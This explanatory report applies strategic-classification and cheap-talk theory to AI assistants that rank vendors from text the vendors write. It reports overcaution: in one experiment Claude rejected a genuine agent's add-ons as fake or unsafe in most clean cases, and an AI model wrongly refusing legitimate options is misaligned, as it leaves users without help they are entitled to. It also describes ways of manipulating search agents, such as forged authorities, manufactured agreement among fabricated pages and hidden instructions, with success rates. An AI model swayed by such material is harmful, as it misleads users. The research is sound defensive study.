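# Strategic classification for AI assistants that rank parties on their own claims

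## What does it mean to rank parties on their own claims?

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects can gain by changing the information the rule uses. The problem has long existed in lending, admissions and spam filtering, where applicants and spammers supply more of whatever the rule rewards once they learn what that is. It now also affects AI systems that search the web and recommend companies or products, because the companies write much of what those systems read.

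### From a question to a recommendation

Suppose the treasurer of a small charity asks ChatGPT which accounting software would suit it. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, and may send narrower queries after the first results. ChatGPT might search for nonprofit bookkeeping tools, then for one product's prices. Google calls the equivalent step in its AI answers "query fan-out". A model generates several related queries at once, and Google's ordinary search index supplies pages for them.

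An assistant is unlikely to link to a page that none of its searches returns. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected daily answers to commercial questions for 90 days, then replayed the questions to expose the searches behind the answers. ChatGPT's own search had retrieved every page it cited. That search favours pages whose titles and paragraphs match the rewritten queries in meaning, and vendors write those titles and paragraphs. Vendors' text therefore has an influence before the assistant starts comparing products.

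Next, a language model reads the search results and judges how well they fit the request. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) treats shopping assistants as a search step that gathers a shortlist (ten Amazon listings per query in its test set), followed by a language model that ranks it. Vendors also supply much of the evidence at this stage, though how much depends on the assistant. In Chen and Koudas's data on US home internet, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. They ran small, cheap versions of both models, and larger versions may cite providers' websites at different rates.

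Sellers of goods in online shops have a more direct route. In *Agentic Commerce*, its documentation for merchants, OpenAI invites approved sellers to upload a feed of titles, descriptions and prices. It asks for factual copy and tells them that recommended extras, such as rich media and reviews, improve ranking. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* tells shoppers that ChatGPT considers product descriptions, among other things, and that OpenAI does not verify reviews or ratings.

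Finally, the treasurer gets two or three names with reasons. Some of these names may not come from the search, since 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions in the home internet data had no supporting page and came from the model's training. But Chen and Koudas also followed a market of small business-software vendors, which is closer to the treasurer's problem. The models had learned little about these brands in training, and a vendor held a stable position only when the search found evidence about it.

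In this report, a *party* is anyone the system ranks who gains from a higher rank, and the *assistant* is the AI system that retrieves text, scores parties and recommends among them. *Self-description* is text about a party that the party wrote or controls. *Exposure* is the selection, citation or recommendation that a rank brings, whether or not it leads to a sale. For example, *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers who revise their content so that AI answers will credit them as a source.

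### The Jury and the Contestant

The standard model of the problem comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper begins with a finding from education research that the number of books in the parents' household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. An admissions office could make good use of this correlation until parents heard about it. Books are cheap, so families could then buy many that nobody will read.

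The game has two players, a Jury that classifies and a Contestant that wants a good classification. Each individual has features *x*, drawn from a known distribution, and a true label *h*(*x*), which is +1 for those the Jury would like to accept and −1 for the rest. Changing features from *x* to *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*), and both players know the cost function. The Jury moves first and publishes a rule *f*, which also gives out +1 or −1. The Contestant studies *f* and replaces each *x* with some Δ(*x*). Then the two collect their payoffs:

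- Jury: the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*)
- Contestant: the average of *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

The Jury's payoff depends on whether its verdict on the altered features matches the truth about the original ones. Unread books don't change how good a student the child is, so *h* still applies to the original features, *x*.

When staying put has zero cost, the Contestant's best response is for an individual whom the rule already accepts to stay. An individual whom the rule rejects moves to the lowest-cost accepted point *y* if *c*(*x*, *y*) is less than 2, the gain from turning −1 into +1, and otherwise stays.

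As an example with invented numbers, suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books and announces that threshold, and each extra book costs 0.03 on the scale where acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. A family will buy up to 66 books, which cost 1.98, but not 67, which cost 2.01, so every family with at least 34 books now gets in. The school could anticipate this and require 166 books instead. Families that started with 100 would still find it worthwhile to reach the threshold and families with 99 would not, so the school would again accept the children it wants, but some deserving families would have to buy dozens of useless books. Hardt and colleagues' main results are algorithms for finding rules that account for people's responses in this way. All of this assumes *commitment*, meaning that the Jury fixes its rule in advance and keeps to it after seeing how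 people respond.

### The assistant as Jury

In the treasurer's case, the Jury is the assistant, or more exactly the company that builds and runs it. The vendors are the Contestants, and they seek exposure instead of admission. The features are the words on their product pages and the fields in their feeds, and the true label is whether the software would suit a small charity.

The *gaming cost*, which is what a party gives up to change its features without improving, has changed most since 2015. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam, where a spammer who removes the malicious link from a message defeats its purpose. A vendor's page has no such constraint, and a language model can rewrite it in seconds. Bagga and colleagues asked seven models, in one sentence, to make a product description rank higher. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a listing up by a little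 over half a place out of ten, on average across five ranking models. The gain is modest, and GPT-4o-mini's rewrites moved listings down, but each attempt costs almost nothing.

If a vendor can turn any page into any other page for less than 2, and the rule accepts at least one page, every rejected vendor moves to an accepted page. The rule then accepts every vendor, so the Jury does no better than it would by ignoring the pages and giving every vendor the same verdict.

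Real assistants are not quite at that limit, because the effort of typing is only part of what discourages a party from changing its claims. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models a platform and a content supplier adapting to each other over many rounds. In the model, the supplier is penalized for editing, for drifting from the facts and for the risk of detection. Language models have made the editing nearly effortless. What a party loses by drifting from the facts, or by getting caught, still depends on the design of the assistant and the market around it.

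The assistant also lacks information that the idealised Jury has. It sees Δ(*x*) but not *x*, doesn't know the true label, and can only guess at each vendor's costs. Xu and colleagues let their platform see each page before and after the rewrite, which most assistants can't, but it must still infer whether a change reflects better content or manipulation. They find that the more closely quality and manipulation go together across pages, the weaker the platform's best penalty on manipulation becomes. Past a threshold the best penalty is zero, because penalising the manipulative style would also penalise good pages that use it.

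Two features of the setting have no counterpart in the 2015 game. The first is that the assistant ranks parties instead of classifying them. A classifier can accept everyone who qualifies, but a ranked list has only one top place, so what a party gains by rewriting its page depends on what rivals have done to theirs. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) analyzes this kind of competition in college admissions with a fixed number of places. Each applicant's score is the product of a skill term and an effort term, and a given amount of effort is equally hard for every applicant. In every equilibrium, everyone works harder, but the ranking and rewards are the same as if no one had made any effort.

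That should reassure the treasurer, who cares only about the order, if two assumptions hold. First, effort has to be equally hard for everyone, but vendors differ in *gaming ability*, meaning how far they will inflate a page for a given reward. Second, skill has to enter the score, so that equal effort earns more for the better applicant, but a sentence on a web page takes the same effort to write whether or not it is true.

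The other difference is that nobody wrote the rule down. Hardt's Jury publishes *f*, whereas OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks search results on "multiple factors". A fuller statement would be hard to give, because the ordering comes out of a language model's training. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had to infer the engines' preferences from their behaviour. For each query they took the two documents whose prominence in the answer differed most, had a language model explain the difference, and merged tens of thousands of these explanations into rules. The rules varied by engine and subject area. The rule also changes over time. In Chen and Koudas's data, two fortnights of ChatGPT answers ten weeks apart shared only 14% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, because the engine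 writes new searches for every answer.

Hiding a rule may not stop people from gaming it. Hardt and colleagues doubted from the start that it would, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its outcomes. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, tested a version of this idea with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loans, and had the models advise on where to put effort without showing the models the rule. In most settings, the advice raised scores about as much as the textbook best response, which assumes knowledge of the rule.

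Anyone can guess what a lender likes, but it is harder to guess what a ranking model favors. Keeping the model's criteria secret hinders vendors who guess more than those who experiment. Bagga and colleagues wrote fifteen rewriting prompts based on common beliefs about what such models favor, and eleven did worse than a plain one-sentence request. Automated search did much better. Prompts tuned by trial and error against four ranking models generally improved on their starting points, including on two models not used in the tuning. Wu and colleagues' rewriting systems, built on the reconstructed rules, raised the prominence of pages by 36% on average.

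### Gaming, improvement and hidden instructions

A vendor can respond to the assistant by adding proper tracking of restricted donations to its software, or by leaving the software alone and adding the words "ideal for charities" to its page. Adding the tracking is *improvement* because it changes the quality the assistant is trying to judge, and the page changes with it. Adding only the words is *gaming* because it changes what the assistant reads but not that quality. Xie and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the changed feature causally affects the quality being judged. In their hiring data, education and computer skills affect whether someone is qualified, so raising them is improvement. Raising previous salary or self-reported years of coding is gaming because neither affects whether someone is qualified.

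Gaming in this sense need not involve lying. A vendor that moves an accurate sentence about donation receipts to the top of its page has changed nothing about its software, and may have helped the treasurer. Much of the literature on writing for AI systems calls such a rewrite "content improvement". Bagga and colleagues, for example, conclude that when the ranking prompt includes a simple warning, rank gains reflect better content and not manipulation. Their main rewriting prompts told the model to stay factual, and only one seller rewrote at a time.

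In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. They ran ten real data-gathering tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram on every target to learn what each could deliver. AI agents acting as sellers then rewrote the tools' descriptions over many rounds, instructed only to get chosen more often, while other agents acting as buyers chose tools from the descriptions alone. The tools never changed, so any rise in a tool's share came from changes to its own description or its rivals'. Whichever of five models the sellers ran on, they came to claim data fields that their tools mostly failed to return. With four of the models, buyers still did well. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied one another until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools, and buyers' success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice.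 The reassuring result of Liu and colleagues' theorem did not carry over either. In seven of ten combinations of seller model and platform, the most capable tool lost at least ten points of market share.

Some pages contain a hidden instruction telling the assistant to rank their product first. A party that does this is trying to take over the assistant's task, whereas a party that games the ranking is trying to change the assistant's estimate of it. The remedy for hidden instructions is to build assistants that do not follow instructions in the pages they read, which is a problem for security engineering. An assistant that ignored every such instruction would still have to decide how to treat the claim "ideal for charities", and strategic classification concerns that decision.

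### Four kinds of input

What the assistant should make of a statement depends on what would stop a worse vendor from making it too.

"Ideal for charities" is a *free claim*, one that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

A vendor might instead refund the whole first year's fee to any charity that leaves. This offer costs the vendor little if its customers stay but could ruin it if many leave. That makes the offer a *costly signal*, an observable act that costs low-quality parties more than high-quality ones. The assistant can use this signal without trusting what the vendor writes, as long as it can tell that the offer is real and binding.

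*Checkable evidence* is material a party can withhold but cannot forge, because the assistant can confirm it with someone else. A certificate number qualifies if the certifying body will answer a query about it. The word "certified" is only a free claim if there is no one to ask. Xu and colleagues' mechanism shows how easy it is to confuse the two. It sensibly gives a rewritten earphone page credit for battery life, sweat resistance and weight, and none for "industry-leading". But it checks those three facts against the vendor's own earlier page, so it catches claims invented during the rewrite and misses any that were already false. Confirming facts independently costs money, and *Paying to Know* (2026) argues that confirmation will stay scarce even when AI agents make comparison easy. A public listing for a used car gives the facts that are easy to publish, such as make, model, mileage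 and price. The paper proposes that buyers' agents pay small sums for verified facts, though an expensive report would not be worth buying for a part that costs £15 to £35.

That leaves *reports by others*: reviews, forum threads, trade press and the outcomes of earlier customers. In the home internet data, 83% of Gemini's citations were to third-party sites, including 13% to Reddit. Vendors are not supposed to write these texts themselves, but Google's guide warns site owners against seeking "inauthentic 'mentions'" across the web, which suggests that some do. A forum post praising charity software counts as a report by others only if its author has no stake in the sale, and the assistant usually cannot tell who wrote it.

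## Do parties already write for AI assistants, and does it pay?

Many software vendors now publish lists of the best products in their own field, such as "The 10 best help desk tools", and put their own product above its rivals. Marketers call this a self-promotional listicle. The format suits AI assistants because the title nearly repeats the buyer's question and the page looks like an independent comparison.

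### How common the lists are

The largest count comes from Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*. The two companies put 18,084 questions about software to six platforms: Google Search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. They then labelled each cited page by type and author. Of the "best of" lists cited, 34% to 47% were self-promotional. In 87% of these the vendor ranked its own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the vendor's interest. Many vendors do this, since the 20 most-cited vendors received only 6% of the citations. Vendors' own lists made up 12% of cited lists in one software category and 76% in another.

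Both companies sell search marketing, so they gain if clients believe that such lists matter. Their questions also differ from the charity treasurer's. Nearly all were requests for a comparison or for alternatives to a named product, and the study's *Methodology & limitations* page reports only 196 about a whole category.

Other counts are lower. Peec AI, which sells data on AI search, analyzed 232,000 citations in March 2026 and put the self-promotional share at 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity. These percentages appear to be shares of all cited pages, whereas Minuttia and Convex Works counted only lists, so the two sets of figures may be compatible. Search Engine Land reports that in professional services, 19.1% of citations to lists went to vendors' own lists and the rest to third parties' lists.

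Most of these pages seem to be recent. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Lily Ray gathered 184 self-promotional lists by 146 brands and dated each by the month it first drew search visitors. The number of new lists rose sharply in 2025. Vendors had reason to expect results, because ChatGPT cited "best" lists more often than any other type of page in Ahrefs' *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (2025).

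### Cited without a recommendation

An AI assistant can cite a vendor's page as a source without recommending the vendor. Ray, a search consultant, measured citations and recommendations separately in Google's AI Overviews. She collected answers to 100 queries of the form "best [category] software" on three dates between April and June 2026. Eighty of the queries produced an AI Overview, and those answers cited 323 self-promotional lists. In 224 cases, or 69%, the answer did not recommend the vendor that wrote the list.

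For "best help desk software", for example, Google cited lists by two vendors, Pylon and Crisp. Both vendors also praised Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout in their lists. Google recommended those three but not Pylon or Crisp. Ray concludes that a small brand's list can help its rivals get recommended.

Her figure doesn't show whether writing a list helps a vendor, because she has no comparison with similar vendors that wrote none. If, to invent some numbers, an obscure vendor had a 5% chance of a recommendation without a list and a 31% chance with one, the list would fail 69% of the time and still be well worth an afternoon's work. The claim about rivals needs a comparison too. Zendesk is well known, and Google might have recommended it whatever Pylon wrote. In the categories Ray examined most closely, the recommended brands usually had far more links and mentions elsewhere on the web than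 the brands that were only cited. She suspects that Google recently changed how it treats these lists, but she reports no rate from before the change.

An experiment at Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, covers more assistants. *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)* (Makosiewicz, 2026) tracked a small set of prompts and pages in ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot over four months. Self-promotion sometimes worked, but at other times an assistant cited a vendor's list and recommended a rival from it. Most citations appeared on some days and not on others. The worst results for the vendor came from pages that an assistant had found but did not cite, so a page can affect an answer even when it is not listed as a source.

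ChatGPT can also recommend a brand without citing it, because it sometimes names brands that it knows only from its training. A vendor that tracks only its citations will therefore miss some successes and count some failures as successes. A citation alone is also worth little if few people follow it. Ray points to a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits.

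The theory therefore needs separate terms for citations and recommendations to describe what a party gains by gaming. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the Contestant wants only a positive verdict. A vendor that is cited but not recommended has spent resources on gaming and may have helped its competitors.

An assistant has some reason to use the lists in this way, because the lower places may be more informative than the top one. A vendor has a motive to put itself first but much less motive to flatter its rivals. Vendors could respond by naming only weak or obscure rivals, which would make the lower places as unreliable as the first.

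### When there is nothing else to read

Self-promotion should work best where the assistant has little other evidence. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested an extreme case and described it in an interview with Scientific American (Pierre-Louis, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). He published a ranking of the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and put Germain first, ahead of some real colleagues who had agreed to appear and some invented ones. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were presenting his ranking as fact.

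He also invented a group of traffic police officers famous for their hula-hooping. During the interview, Pierre-Louis typed the topic into Google, and the AI Overview described two of the fictional officers, with their names and cities.

Nobody else had written about either subject, so Germain's page had no competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take his title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the assistant still named him as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article explained that it was false.

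These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how often self-promotion worked. They fit Makosiewicz's hypothesis that it works best when the assistant knows little about the brand, the page closely fits the question, and the site has some standing. They also fit Ray's finding that assistants keep recommending famous brands in crowded markets. Accounting software for small charities falls between the help-desk and hot-dog examples, because some vendors are well known but a narrow question, such as one about donation receipts in one country, might turn up only one vendor's page.

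### What Google and OpenAI publish about it

Google's *Spam policies* page defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google added the words about AI on May 15, 2026, and PPC Land (2026) describes the change as a clarification of existing rules. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. The practices on the page include hidden text and mass-producing pages that add little value. A single list in which a vendor openly prefers its own product does not clearly fall under either.

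In its guide to its AI features, Google tells website owners that they don't need to write in a special way for AI systems. It also warns that publishing a separate page for every variation of a query counts as spam if it's done to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

Penalties would raise the gaming cost, and Google may already have imposed some. Ray examined more than 40 sites, some of them her clients', that began losing search traffic around January 20, 2026. Many had hundreds of self-promotional lists. Most had also mass-produced other pages, often with AI, so the lists may not have caused the decline. In many cases the decline spread from the folder that held the lists to the whole site. A penalty of that kind discourages an established company far more than a new site with no visitors, which has almost nothing to lose.

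On its page about shopping research, a ChatGPT feature that compares products, OpenAI says the system reads product pages directly and avoids "low-quality or spammy sites". On its shopping help page, OpenAI cautions that labels such as "Most popular", which ChatGPT writes and displays on product images, are not verified statements and may draw on third-party data. A seller's claim could therefore reach the shopper as a label in ChatGPT's own words.

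A test by the firm Podqi suggests that filtering is incomplete. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that Podqi asked three chatbots questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy them. Risky sites, such as shops that impersonated a real retailer or sold knockoffs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands lost out to the fakes most often.

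### Fabricated evidence in a controlled test

Field data can't separate a page's effect from other differences between vendors. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) isolates that effect with a test called *SearchGEO*, which changes the search results and keeps the question the same. The test has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with a target product or service that a manipulator wants the assistant to recommend. The assistant searches Google through a program that can replace one to three of the top results with fabricated pages. Each question runs once with clean results and six times with different manipulations, for 308 cases per model. A manipulation succeeds only if the final answer recommends the target, so a citation alone does not count.

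Across 13 models, success ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. All the developers' models in the test date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer models have since appeared. The type of manipulation mattered as much as the model:

| What the fabricated material does | Average success, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hides an instruction to the assistant in a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
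| Hides false evidence in a page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Puts the claim only in the search summary | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Forges an authoritative source | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Manufactures agreement among several sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Combines a forged authority with sources that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, because the models had largely learned not to follow instructions on web pages. Many models still accepted the pages' claims, however, which supports treating hidden instructions as a separate problem.

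A further test on Gemini 3 Flash examined why agreement between sources is so persuasive. The manipulation succeeded 39% of the time with one fabricated source, 55% with two of different kinds, and 77% with three. Repeating one forged authority two or three times made almost no difference, and its position in the results also had little effect. The model responded to the number of apparently separate sources and had no good way to detect that one author had written them all.

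Chen and colleagues added a general warning to the model's instructions to examine sources and check them against one another. This cut the success rate of manipulation from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. In 15% of the cases where the combined attack failed to win a recommendation, the answer still moved noticeably toward the target.

The most resistant models avoided the fabricated pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified them as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini, at 0.8%, searched very little and seemed to rely on prior knowledge. That protects the user from an invented product, but it would also exclude an excellent new one.

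Models can also be too suspicious. In a smaller experiment, they advised on installing add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent, in ten sensitive situations such as handling payroll. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of them, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or a genuine way of adding to it as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini made no such errors. But when the experimenters added fabricated pages that agreed with one another, GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly everything in the main test, recommended the invented add-on all ten times, while Claude refused every time.

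Claude's over-rejection seems to have been narrow. It did not occur in 11 clean tests with another agent and with ordinary developer tools, or in four milder, read-only versions of the OpenClaw tasks. Still, an assistant that recommended nothing would get a perfect score on a test that counts only successful manipulations, so a fair test has to include honest parties and count how many the assistant turns away.

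*SearchGEO* assumes that the manipulator has already reached the top of the search results, which is often the hard part. A scam site normally has to get past a search engine's spam filters before an assistant can read it, but the experiment bypassed those filters. This may help explain why the Gemini models did badly here while Gemini showed the fewest risky shops in Podqi's test. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. GPT-5.4-mini also judged every answer, including its own, though Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with its verdicts on a sample.

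### Publishers that learn from the ranking

The fabricated pages in *SearchGEO* don't change, but real vendors can keep revising a page based on the results. Researchers study this process as a ranking competition, in which several publishers start from the same document and compete on one query. After each round, the publishers see how a search system ranked their documents, without scores or reasons, and then all rewrite at the same time.

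In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play this game. They simulated 450 games of 30 rounds between untrained copies of a model, saved the top-ranked and bottom-ranked documents from each round, and trained the model to write more like the top-ranked ones and less like the bottom-ranked ones. The trained model then played 50 new games of 30 rounds against untrained opponents. With five players, each would win 20% of rounds by chance. The best trained model, a version of Mistral, won 60% of rounds against a mixture of other models and 75% against untrained copies of itself. Before training, it had been the weakest of the four models.

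Most of the model's advantage came from training against rivals that were also adapting, rather than just from learning what the search system ranked highly. When Mordo and colleagues trained the same model on ranked documents from outside any competition, it won only 29% of rounds against the mixed opponents.

The skill partly carried over to other search systems. A model trained with one system won 44% to 58% of rounds under three others, while a model trained with a different system won only 27% to 29% under other systems, so how well the skill transfers depends on the system used in training. A vendor may be able to practice on a freely available search model and use what it learns against an assistant whose ranking rule it can't see.

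The lead shrank as the games went on. By round 30 the untrained publishers had improved, and all the players had drifted toward similar, highly relevant documents. The game did not reward truth, so this drift may not have been harmless. Mordo and colleagues checked how many sentences in each rewritten document followed from the original, and even for the first four rounds they report only that more than half did. The experiments were also small, with models under 10 billion parameters and documents of about 150 words, and most of the search systems simply measured how close a text was in meaning to the query. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about whether an assistant finds a page than about whether it recommends the product.

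Copying is what theory predicts when a search system ranks by relevance alone, because a publisher can do well by imitating whatever came first last time. A search engine can discourage it by giving credit for novelty. In one standard method, each document's score is

*λ* × relevance + (1 − *λ*) × difference from the documents already ranked above it,

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, show that such rules can have a cost. With some of them there is no equilibrium, which means that whatever the publishers have written, at least one could gain by rewriting. The pages might then never settle. Reinman and colleagues also design rules that reward diversity and guarantee an equilibrium. Their publishers know the ranking rule and can produce any document at no cost, and novelty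 in their model concerns the subject of a page and not its accuracy. A search engine that rewards difference could still end up with a varied set of false claims.

### Does the ranking still follow quality?

For the treasurer, the main danger is that the pages that rank well stop being the better pages. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *CHASE* over 20 rounds in six domains: retail, video games, books, web questions, news and debate. Each domain had 20 queries, with five to ten documents per query. A fixed language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the documents. A simple statistical model then compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 measurable features, such as length, readability and number of citations, and picked the five that best predicted success. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote each losing document with a probability of about 29%, moving it toward the winners' average on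 those five features. It was instructed to keep the facts unchanged.

A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues calculated a rank correlation, *ρ*, between the documents' closeness to the winners' profile and their quality scores. A *ρ* of 1 means that the documents most like the winners are also the best, and a *ρ* of 0 means that resemblance to a winner doesn't predict quality.

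The correlation *ρ* fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. The falls ranged from 0.018 in books to 0.107 in web questions. Rewriting alone does not seem to explain most of this. In a control where documents were rewritten toward randomly chosen features, *ρ* changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news. When the documents followed the ranking instead, *ρ* fell by 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 in those domains.

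These changes are small. Even before anyone optimized, looking like a winner was only weakly correlated with quality, and in retail *ρ* fell from 0.110 to 0.063. The documents did not generally get worse, and in retail their quality scores rose. They also did not become much more alike, although *CHASE* stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation".

The rule about facts probably limited the damage. Another model audited 3,472 rewrites and flagged fabrication in only 3.4%. The sellers in Tang and colleagues' *Toolflation* had no such rule and gradually began making false claims. Real vendors fall between these two cases, because law and reputation restrain some from making such claims and marketing targets push others toward them.

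*CHASE* also found that in some domains, documents with more citations and other signs of evidence tended to rank lower once other features were taken into account. Gao and colleagues warn that this is only an association. But if the same pattern held for a real assistant, a vendor that learned from the rankings would have a reason to remove the sources from its page, and the assistant would lose the material it most needs to check the vendor's claims.

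The simulated creators had a clearer view of what ranks well than most vendors get, but they did not plan ahead or anticipate their rivals' moves. The 25 features may also miss much of what makes a document good, and human ratings correlated only moderately (0.58) with the automated quality scores. The ranking model also never changed, whereas a real developer would update it, perhaps using pages that vendors had already rewritten to rank well under the previous version.

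## When can a free, uncheckable claim tell the assistant anything?

If a free claim such as "ideal for charities" raises a vendor's rank, vendors of poor charity software have as much reason to make it as vendors of good charity software. Once they all make it, the phrase no longer helps the assistant tell them apart.

### How copying empties a phrase

Suppose that half of all vendors are good for charities and that every good one makes the claim. A share *g* of the bad ones copy it. Among 200 vendors, 100 good ones and 100*g* bad ones then make the claim, so the chance that a claimant is good is

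100 / (100 + 100*g*) = 1 / (1 + *g*).

If no bad vendor copies, this chance is 100%. If half of them copy, it falls to 67%, and if all of them do, it falls to 50%, which is what the assistant would have guessed without reading any page.

Bad vendors have a reason to keep copying the phrase until all of them use it. When *g* is 0.5, a vendor with the phrase has a 67% chance of being good, while a vendor without it is certainly bad, so any bad vendor without the phrase would rank higher by adding it. The same is true when *g* is 0.9, because a vendor with the phrase still has a 53% chance of being good. Good vendors also have a reason to keep the phrase, since the assistant would take them for bad ones if they dropped it.

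Something close to this happened in the tool market that Tang and colleagues built. Once the sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash had copied one another's claims, buyers relied on a tool's position in the list instead. Tools that could answer almost nothing then won between a quarter and two fifths of the choices.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models a sender of unknown type who wants the receiver to cooperate, and gives a short general proof that in every equilibrium the receiver's response doesn't depend on the message. Suppose two messages led to different degrees of cooperation. Every type of sender wants more cooperation, so every type would send the message that brings more, and that message would carry no information about the sender's type.

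### Babbling and the size of the conflict

An equilibrium here is a pattern of claims and responses that neither side wants to depart from. According to the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), this requires each type of sender to choose the message that serves it best, given how the receiver responds. The receiver must respond as well as it can given its beliefs about the sender, and those beliefs must follow from which types send each message.

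In a *babbling* equilibrium, what vendors write is unrelated to their quality, and the assistant decides as if it had read nothing. Such an equilibrium always exists, because vendors have no reason to make their claims informative if the assistant ignores them, and the assistant is right to ignore uninformative claims. Theory can therefore show that free claims could inform the assistant, but showing that they will requires a further argument. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) offers one. It assumes that better senders never make lower claims. Under a standard condition on preferences, senders and receivers who keep adjusting to each other then converge on a single outcome, and the argument favors informative equilibria over babbling.

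How much a free claim can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*, the founding paper on the subject. In the standard example, the sender, here a software vendor, knows its software's true score for charities, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The assistant wants to rate the software at its true score, while the vendor wants a rating that is higher by a fixed amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rating and the one it wants.

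Suppose *b* is 10 points. Exact scores can't be credible, because if the assistant believed them, every vendor would add 10. If the assistant learned to subtract 10, vendors would add 20. But a vaguer claim can be credible. Suppose vendors can say only "below 30" or "above 30", and the assistant rates these claims at the midpoints, 15 and 65. A vendor with a true score of 29 would like a rating of 39. That is 24 points from 15 and 26 points from 65, so it prefers to say "below 30", which is true. A vendor with a true score of 31 would like 41, which is closer to 65, so it also tells the truth. The assistant can believe the low claim because a rating of 65 is too far above what a low-scoring vendor wants.

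In general, each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so a larger *b* leaves room for fewer intervals. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Truthful AI Advisors* that a bias of 1 point allows seven intervals, 4 points allow four, 8 allow three and 12 allow two. At 25 points or more, only babbling remains.

A vendor competing for the top rank has a far larger bias than that. If its software deserves a score of 20, the vendor wants 100, not 30. In this model, an ordinary claim of quality in a ranking gives the assistant no information.

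Language models do not necessarily write the way the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the role of the sender and told them the true value, the bias and the payoffs. Across almost 40,000 messages, the models usually stated the true value plus the bias, so any reader who knows the bias can subtract it. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, the messages averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 for the most informative equilibrium. These averages leave out one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. Inability to act strategically doesn't fully explain these results, because the reasoning models often named a correct interval when the prompt gave the number of intervals.

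These senders wrote one message each and never saw how a reader responded. Tang and colleagues' sellers saw every rival's description and how often buyers had chosen it, and they could rewrite their own in every round. Vendors are much more like those sellers, so the assistant shouldn't count on being able to subtract the exaggeration from their claims.

### When everyone knows what the party wants

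In Crawford and Sobel's model, the rating a vendor wants depends on its true score. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a vendor can sometimes be informative even if it wants to be recommended whatever its true score, though such a vendor seems a worse source.

Their example is a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure it is the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does. If the lawmaker followed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, so its advice would be worthless.

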